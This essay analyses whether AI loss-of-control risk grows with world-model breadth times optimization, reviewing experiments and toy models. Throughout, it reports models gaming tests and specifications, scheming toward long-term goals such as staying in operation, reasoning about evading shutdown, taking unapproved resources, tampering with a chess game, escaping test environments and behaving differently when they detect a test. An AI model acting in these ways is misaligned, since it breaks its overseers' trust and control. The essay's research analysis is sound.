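In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with written reasoning switched on and off. They scored the models on five tendencies: exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, seeking power, favoring AI over human interests, and pleasing users at the expense of truth or safety. The average score was 18% to 33% higher with reasoning on. One model's average rose from 0.29 to 0.39. Its stored knowledge was the same in both modes, so the difference came from how it used that knowledge.

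This experiment gives some evidence that more search makes bad behavior more likely, but little evidence about strategy. Favoring AI stood out most among the five tendencies, and a model can favor AI in a single answer without planning to gain power. Reasoning also made the models better at working on their own, so the experiment raised their general ability along with their search.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a weaker result on specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something nobody intended. In one of its eight settings, a sales agent can't reach its quota with genuine sales but could record an invalid one. In another, a model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In a third, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing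 it.

In one experiment, six models each had a small and a large reasoning allowance, which for some models meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All six gamed their tasks more often with the larger allowance, but the error margins overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. Longer reasoning can help a model find an exploit or a reason not to use it. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with the larger allowance.

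### More optimization in training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that could lead a model to evade shutdown, copy itself, hide unwanted behavior or otherwise pursue instrumental goals. But models with different training usually differ in other ways too, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the training method.

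Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of this problem by running the benchmark on 16 saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

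| Stage of training | Responses that GPT-4o marked, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After pairs of answers | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Final model | 9 (12%) |

More optimization therefore didn't steadily increase instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers to math and coding problems does little to encourage a model to acquire resources or preserve itself, and may narrow the range of its outputs.

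The peak is doubtful, though. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200. GPT-4o had marked 46% of them, so a judge that marked responses at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, but a judge that marked nothing would have agreed with GPT-4o just as often. The decline is better supported, since the rate for the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think also fell, from 36% after training on example answers to 22% at the end.

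Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the same two versions of the 32B model and found a change in the opposite direction, with specification gaming 32% more frequent in the final version. It also rose in three other pairs of models, by up to 170%, after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. InstrumentalEval measures reasoning about shutdown, copying and deception, while the gaming tests count actions that earn a high score. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so it could plausibly strengthen the habit of seeking them without strengthening any interest in survival.

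Part of the increase in gaming came from the models becoming more capable. Before reinforcement learning, they had trouble making progress in some of the harder settings, so they never got far enough to cheat. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training had included so much coding.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI comes closest to varying optimization and knowledge independently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late copy of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other a grader that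 rewards honesty. The model then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials in each cell.

| Copy of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

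The same information had about five times as much effect on the late copy. If knowledge and optimization contributed separately, it would have affected both copies about equally. Instead, further training changed how strongly the model acted on what it believed. But Højmark and colleagues varied the content of a belief, not how much the model knew, so the experiment doesn't test breadth. It also doesn't involve power, since the model broke a promise to finish a piece of coding.

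### Flawed rewards in narrow settings

In earlier work, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied stronger optimization in much simpler systems. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine rewards that were close to what a designer would want but not quite the same. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse at what the designer wanted, and in four the decline was sudden.

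In the traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on a highway and the agent controls one that is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 25 meters per second. If it stays where it is, the others continue at 30 and the average is 19 × 30 ÷ 20 = 28.5, but the waiting car's passenger never completes the journey. Small networks in the experiment learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car.

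Pan and colleagues defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They counted larger networks, longer training, finer actions and better observations as ways to increase it, which combines breadth with optimization much as Steinhardt's later essay does. But they varied these one at a time, so we can tell their effects apart. Longer training in the Atari game eventually lowered the true score. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely gave it more possible actions without enlarging its network, and this also lowered the true score. More testing in the epidemic simulation gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true score. Each of these three checks used only one simulation.

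This supports part of the narrow-search claim, because strong optimization made agents exploit flawed rewards even though they modeled nothing outside a small simulation. But the car only stood still, and no agent could act on the people who wrote its reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimization more precisely. They used a large neural network in place of human raters and treated its score as the true score. They trained a smaller network to imitate its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller network's score while tracking the true score. They optimized with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

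The true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the true score, and d is the square root of the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. For selection from n answers, that distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the small network, and R peaks when d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and gives the approximate number of bits of selection.

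| Answers generated | Bits of selection | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The larger model, which presumably knew more, started with better answers and gained less from selection. But its true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization, and the gap between the small network's score and the true score was almost the same. So the amount of selection mattered much more than the size of the model that produced the answers.

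Two model sizes are a small sample, and later work has found a larger difference. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion under methods that train directly on people's preferences. The rise and fall has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others found the same shape without using a separate reward network.

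### Changing goals, options and hints

Experiments on breadth are harder to design because nobody can remove half of a language model's knowledge and leave the rest intact. Researchers have mostly changed the model's situation instead.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary short task and a set of tools. They could add a long-term goal, such as staying in operation, as well as pressure, monitoring, or hints about how to pursue the goal. They measured how often agents schemed, meaning covertly pursued a misaligned goal. Adding the long-term goal had the largest effect and raised all five agents to a high rate of scheming. The agents' knowledge and tools stayed the same, so the experiment shows that the objective and its horizon matter but does not test the importance of a broad world model.

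The hints are more relevant to the dispute because a hint supplies part of a plan, which leaves the agent less to search for. The Qwen models schemed almost every time after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. This fits the earlier argument that how much search a strategy requires depends on how good the agent's starting options are.

The rates mean little outside the benchmark because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during development. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues also varied agents' tools and prompts, the stakes, and the oversight in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, but they used four realistic settings. Elstner reports that agents almost never schemed by default, and that the highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and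 goal-directedness could produce high rates, but prompts from real products rarely did.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers changed one feature at a time and ran each model 168 times.

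The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models each did so in about 17% of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and the other six each did so in at most 6.5%. All ten models had broad knowledge and could plan well enough to finish nearly every task by the official route. Those abilities therefore don't determine whether a model takes a shortcut, which fits the joint claim's description of them as necessary but not sufficient.

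Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs (1.9%) to 37 in 210 (17.6%). Misbehavior became more common even though the agents had fewer options, so a narrower set of workable actions isn't always safer. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

Agents also used the shortcut more often when it was useful. When the rules allowed it, they used it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task, but only once if it didn't. One would expect this if agents choose shortcuts for their consequences. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no good evidence of coherent planning against users. Agents usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that stalled.

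### Two ways to win at chess

Palisade Research's 2025 chess study can be read as an experiment on breadth. Language-model agents had to beat a strong chess engine, and some tampered with the game. An ordinary chess engine with the same goal would never tamper, because it can only choose chess moves. Yet it searches for a win far more thoroughly than a language model does, so if strong search alone were enough to produce tampering, the engine should be more likely to tamper than the language model.

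The comparison doesn't show whether the agents tampered because of their broader world model or their broader action space. The evolved noughts-and-crosses player that crashed its opponents shows that an unusual move can be enough to win if the opponent has a suitable flaw. Experiments could separate the two explanations by letting a language model choose only legal chess moves, or by adding computer commands to the engine's list of moves without describing what they do. The restricted language model couldn't tamper, however broad its world model. The engine might come to tamper if it could play enough games to learn that some commands lead to wins.

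Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues regard the chess setting as a toy, and it is an odd one for studying ambition. The permitted methods are also somewhat unclear, since an agent told to win may not know that winning by means other than ordinary play is unwelcome. The same ambiguity affected early tests of whether models resist shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a follow-up analysis attributed much of the resistance in one of these tests to unclear instructions.

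### Obstacles to separating the two

Comparing older and newer models is easy, but it usually can't separate the effects of breadth and optimization because newer models tend to have more of both. They learn from more text, train longer by reinforcement learning, reason for longer and have more tools. Comparing models by size doesn't isolate breadth either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out that developers who use computing power efficiently increase a model's size and its training text together, so the number of parameters alone is an ambiguous measure of ability.

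Contrived scenarios have a different problem, which is that a model may recognize it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show one of OpenAI's later models treating a conflict between user and grader as a test and choosing the user's preference for that reason. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of 1,680 transcripts contained clear remarks about a test, but models don't necessarily write down everything that affects them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and gained access to outside systems (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*; Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Incidents like these, which happen outside planned experiments, lack a comparison group.

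No experiment has measured a catastrophic strategy. These studies measure smaller behaviors, such as breaking a promise, misusing a budget and writing about how one might avoid shutdown. Huang and colleagues tested longer schemes in 400 simulated cases, but note that a real loss of control would become fully visible only after containment had failed. To apply the results to catastrophic strategies, researchers have to assume that small misbehavior and a large strategy depend on breadth and search in similar ways. That assumption is weakest for knowledge of people and institutions, because a takeover would need much more of this knowledge than a coding shortcut does.

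### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment to separate the effects of breadth and optimization would need four kinds of agent, combining a narrow or broad world model with weak or strong search. To vary breadth, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same amount of text, one on an ordinary mixture and the other on a mixture in which unrelated text replaces material about computer systems, organizations and human oversight. Every agent would have the same tools, objective and horizon.

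With weak search, the agent would carry out the first plan it produced. With strong search, it would produce 1,000 plans and carry out the best one, which is about 10 bits of selection. Each task would have an honest method that usually works and a forbidden method that works better. The three claims about which ingredients are needed predict different patterns of forbidden behavior.

| Claim | Narrow model, weak search | Narrow model, strong search | Broad model, weak search | Broad model, strong search |
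|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Rare | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Narrow-search | Rare | Common | Either | Common |
| Breadth-alone | Rare | Either | Common | Common |

The researchers would have to check that the two networks are about equally good at the honest method. Otherwise the narrow one might avoid the forbidden method only because it can't use the tools. They would also have to test whether removing the text had removed the knowledge, since a network can infer some of it from the remaining text.

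How the agents choose the best plan matters as much as the number of plans. If the researchers run all 1,000 plans in copies of the environment and keep the most successful, even a narrow network could find the forbidden method by chance, as the evolved programs did. If each network has to predict the results of its own plans, the narrow one may rank that method low because it hasn't learned why the method works. The experiment could therefore support the joint claim under prediction and the narrow-search claim under trial and error.

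The experiment would also need many runs. Suppose agents use the forbidden method 20% of the time when they have both ingredients and 5% of the time otherwise. The effect of combining the ingredients, beyond their separate effects, is 20 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 15 points. With 300 runs of each kind of agent, the standard error is about 3 points, so the effect would be easy to detect. *Instrumental Choices* ran each model 21 times under each condition. With 21 runs of each kind of agent, the standard error is about 12 points, nearly as large as the effect.

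## Whether risk grows with the product of the two

A two-by-two experiment could not confirm the product claim, even with thousands of runs. It could show that breadth and strong search have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but many formulas have that property. The product claim is more specific because it implies that doubling either one alone doubles the risk.

### What multiplying them would mean

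Doubling a quantity makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because 0°C doesn't mean an absence of heat. The choice of scale also matters for optimization strength. A system that picks the best of 1,000 plans exerts about 10 bits of selection, and one that picks the best of a million exerts about 20. The product claim implies that the second system carries twice the risk if optimization is measured in bits, but a thousand times the risk if it is measured in plans compared, and these can't both be right. Breadth has the same problem, since one can count the outcomes within a system's reach or take the logarithm of that count, as empowerment does. There is no agreed unit for the breadth of a world model.

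Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a different objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which considers several factors in AI risk, including capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence. Multiplying these factors assumes that each is necessary, because the product is zero whenever any factor is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki think this assumption needs a separate justification for each route to catastrophe. For example, a system that acts only once can do lasting damage, and a system without tools can affect the world through people who act on its answers.

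The same objection applies to breadth and optimization. The product claim includes the joint claim, because it assigns zero risk to any system that lacks either ingredient. It therefore misses the risk from a knowledgeable adviser that does no search of its own, if criminals can do the planning themselves.

If a system has a 10% chance of finding a catastrophic plan and a 20% chance of choosing such a plan once it has found one, multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of both. But these numbers don't measure breadth and optimization separately, because each factor affects both. Broader knowledge helps a system find plans and also affects which plan looks best, while stronger optimization affects which plan it chooses and also finds more plans through longer search.

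Risk can also mean expected harm, which is the chance of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Bengio and colleagues expect both to rise as developers put more computing power into agents. If doubling the computing power raised each by half, expected harm would be 2.25 times as large. But the two factors multiplied here aren't breadth and optimization. Developers can use computing power to increase either, so the total amount used doesn't show which of them caused the rise in expected harm.

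### An agent that sometimes looks ahead

Two toy models show what a product of breadth and optimization might look like. The first extends the earlier example of an agent that can shut down or stay on and reach any of N other end states. An agent that always chooses by end states stays on with probability N/(N + 1). Suppose instead that it does so only with probability q, and otherwise picks its first move at random. It then stays on with probability

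q × N/(N + 1) + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q(N − 1)/(2(N + 1))

The 1/2 comes from random choice, and the rest is a tilt toward staying on. The tilt is q times a number that depends only on N. It is zero if q = 0, because the agent then ignores the end states. It is also zero if N = 1, because each first move then leads to a single end state.

An agent with three alternatives that always chooses by end states stays on 75% of the time. An agent with 99 alternatives that does so only half the time stays on 74.5% of the time, so the extra alternatives almost exactly make up for its inconsistency.

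The tilt is the product of q and a measure of breadth that levels off as N grows. Doubling q doubles the tilt, but when q = 1, doubling N from 99 alternatives to 198 raises it only from 49 points to 49.5. A developer who cut an agent's alternatives from 198 to 99 would therefore barely reduce the tilt.

q measures how often predicted outcomes guide the agent's choice, not how strongly the agent optimizes. An agent that always compares two end states and one that always compares a thousand both have q = 1 and, as before, stay on equally often. The formula is the same as the earlier one for an agent with discount rate γ, with q in place of γ. An agent that looks ahead half the time therefore stays on as often as one that always looks ahead but has γ = 0.5, so an observer with only a record of shutdowns couldn't tell unreliable planning from a short horizon.

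### A system that picks the best of many plans

The other toy model generalizes the earlier example of an agent whose harmful plans can slip past an approval model. A share f of the available plans are catastrophic and score higher than every harmless plan, and the system takes the best of n random plans. It avoids catastrophe only if all n are harmless, so the chance that it chooses a catastrophic one is

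1 − (1 − f)^n

While f × n is small, this is very close to f × n.

| Plans compared (n) | f = 0 | f = 1 in 1,000,000 | f = 1 in 10,000 | f = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic explains why people use this kind of search for good purposes. *RSRCC* (2026) describes a method for building a test of how well AI systems understand changes in aerial and satellite images. It gives the formula for the chance that at least one of several candidate descriptions is good enough to keep.

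Breadth enters the model through f. A Go program has f = 0, because none of its moves is catastrophic, and no amount of search changes that. When f is small, doubling either f or n doubles the risk. This is the strongest support for the claim that risk grows with the product, but it holds only if we measure optimization by n, the number of plans compared. If we measure it in bits instead, each additional bit doubles the risk, so going from 10 bits to 11 has the same effect as doubling f. At zero bits the risk is still f, because the system carries out the first plan it thinks of.

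A similar product is a proven upper limit on the risk of catastrophe from a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a set of human demonstrations by score, then picks at random from the top share t instead of always taking the best. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result that a quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/t times as often as people did. If one human action in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top thousandth, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1%. It could be much lower, because catastrophic actions may not score well enough to be in the top thousandth.

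Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A system trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the real goal in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1% of demonstrations. Limiting selection reduced the damage from a bad score but left little room to improve on people.

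### Where the product breaks down

A probability can't exceed 100%, so f × n can't be a good estimate of the risk when it is large. If f is one in a million, going from 1,000 plans to 2,000 doubles the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, but going from one million to two million raises it only from 63% to 86%. If a system compares ten million plans, halving the search would reduce the chance only from about 99.995% to 99.3%. Reducing f a thousandfold instead would reduce it to 1%.

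A system that learned from human plans may start with a high f, since people lie, cheat and seize power. An online post, *when to use quantilization*, points out that a teacher may forget to list some failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes he often makes himself. Suppose 1% of human plans for closing a budget gap involve fraud, and these plans save the most money. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would commit fraud every time without violating the guarantee.

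*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which the effect of optimization depends on how often a system already produces the output that its evaluator overrates. The system has five possible outputs, each with a fixed probability, a true value and a score from a faulty evaluator. In one version, the evaluator gives its highest score to a nearly worthless output that the system produces only 0.5% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of eight outputs raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68, because the evaluator is right about most of the other possible outputs. With 100 outputs, the system returns the nearly worthless one 39% of the time, and the average falls to 0.29. In another version, the evaluator overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. Picking the higher-scoring of two outputs raises that share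 to 75% and cuts the average true value to 0.18. Two systems with the same optimization strength can therefore be on opposite sides of the peak in true value, as in the measured curves for language models.

The model also assumes that catastrophic plans get the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) separates the number of samples with a given property, about n times the property's frequency, from how well the selection step picks them out. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is catastrophic, the system chooses a catastrophic plan with probability f however many plans it compares. If harmless plans score higher, more search makes the system safer. Whether risk grows with the product therefore depends on a conflict between the score and what people want, and neither breadth nor optimization measures that conflict.

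The difficulty of the task also matters. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) covers questions that a language model rarely answers acceptably. As the model produces more answers to such a question, the selected one is more likely to be a bad answer that the checker wrongly accepted. If every answer is bad and each has a 1% chance of being accepted, there is a 63% chance that the checker accepts at least one of 100 answers. An agent whose honest options have all failed is in a similar position.

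Finally, f doesn't have to rise with breadth. A narrow system may have f = 0, and one that knows enough about people and computers to propose a takeover has a higher f. But as systems understand more of what people object to, f could fall again. If better understanding cut f from one in a million to one in a hundred million while the number of plans compared rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the risk would fall tenfold, even though both breadth and optimization had increased.

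A wider range of possible behavior doesn't guarantee a worse result either. Wahi proves that if one method can produce every behavior that another can, its worst case is at least as bad. When that condition fails, the method with the wider range can have the better worst case. Suppose a system has three equally likely outputs, and the evaluator overrates one of them. A method that can shift the probabilities a lot, but only away from the overrated output, exploits the flaw less than one that can shift them slightly toward it.

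### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes rules for AI based on a combination of three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much human oversight. Generality is breadth of scope, including the ability to do tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence, which Aguirre counts as strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. An auction bot is mainly autonomous, a small language model is mainly general, and AlphaGo is mainly intelligent. He regards systems with mainly one property as the least problematic, expects more risk from those that combine two, and thinks the most acute risks come from those with all three.

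His proposed requirements become stricter with each strong property:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus measures such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |

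A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Aguirre also wants developers of systems with all three properties to be liable for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. Ordinary liability would apply if a system was weak, narrow or passive. He argues that the world should not build a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until someone shows that it can be controlled. However, systems that are strong in all three could still be approved under the table of requirements, and the outright ban covers only models above certain limits on computing power.

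Aguirre's properties don't match breadth and optimization exactly. Generality covers both a broad world model and a broad action space. Intelligence can come from stored knowledge or from search, and a system can be autonomous while optimizing very little, like the 2010 selling program. The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre warns that pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Driving is a narrow task, but cars needed wide knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough to be safe.

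He makes an exception for especially dangerous uses. An AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Multiplying the three properties would make such a system look nearly harmless.

### Steps, products and thresholds

Aguirre assigns tiers by counting a system's strong properties. Suppose every property is rated either 0.1 (weak) or 1 (strong). Each additional strong property then multiplies the product by ten, so counting strong properties ranks systems in the same order as multiplying their ratings. The two methods can rank systems differently when some ratings fall between 0.1 and 1. The ratings below are invented, and a rating of at least 0.8 counts as strong.

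| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties | Product | Strong in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bot | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Expert that only answers questions | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | No |
| Assistant just below every cutoff | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 | No |
| Assistant just above every cutoff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.51 | Yes |

Counting strong properties puts the assistant that falls just below the cutoffs under lighter rules than the auction bot, although it is 34 times as risky by the product. A small improvement to that assistant raises its product by half but moves it from no requirements to the strictest ones short of a ban. A rule that applies only to systems with all three properties treats the first three systems the same. Aguirre's steps are easier for a regulator to apply than a product, since an official only has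 to decide whether each property is strong. But they give developers a reason to stay just below several cutoffs at once.

The risk itself may have something like a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI would need sufficient ability in key areas, such as hacking and deception, to escape human control. Aguirre notes that a task with 20 steps requires about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 90% reliability the chance is only 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 3% makes success more than four times as likely, while cutting it from 3% to 1% raises the chance by only about half. The chance of success would follow the same pattern for a takeover plan with many steps and no room for mistakes.

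Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a smooth version of a threshold, though they don't estimate its numbers. With breadth x and optimization y, each rated from 0 to 1, one example is

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = −6 + 2x + 2y + 6xy

| | y = 0 | y = 0.5 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| x = 0.5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 50% |
| x = 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |

A product with the same maximum would give about 49% when one ingredient is at half strength, almost the same as this curve. When both are at half strength, it would give about 25%, compared with 7.6% here. Researchers who varied only one ingredient at a time, keeping the other at full strength, could therefore mistake this curve for a product. The curve also never reaches zero, so systems that lack one ingredient still carry some risk.

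The combined effect doesn't require the xy term. With u = −6 + 4x + 4y, either ingredient alone gives a risk of 12%, and both together give 88%. Researchers running the two-by-two experiment would find a large combined effect, although the formula only adds the ingredients before converting the total into a probability. To tell these formulas apart, they would need to test at least three levels of each ingredient and agree on what counts as half of each.

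The difference matters most for predictions about future systems. Suppose a system at half strength on both ingredients misbehaves in 7.6% of tests. Bringing one ingredient to full strength would double that rate to about 15% if risk is a product, but would raise it to 50% if risk follows the threshold curve.
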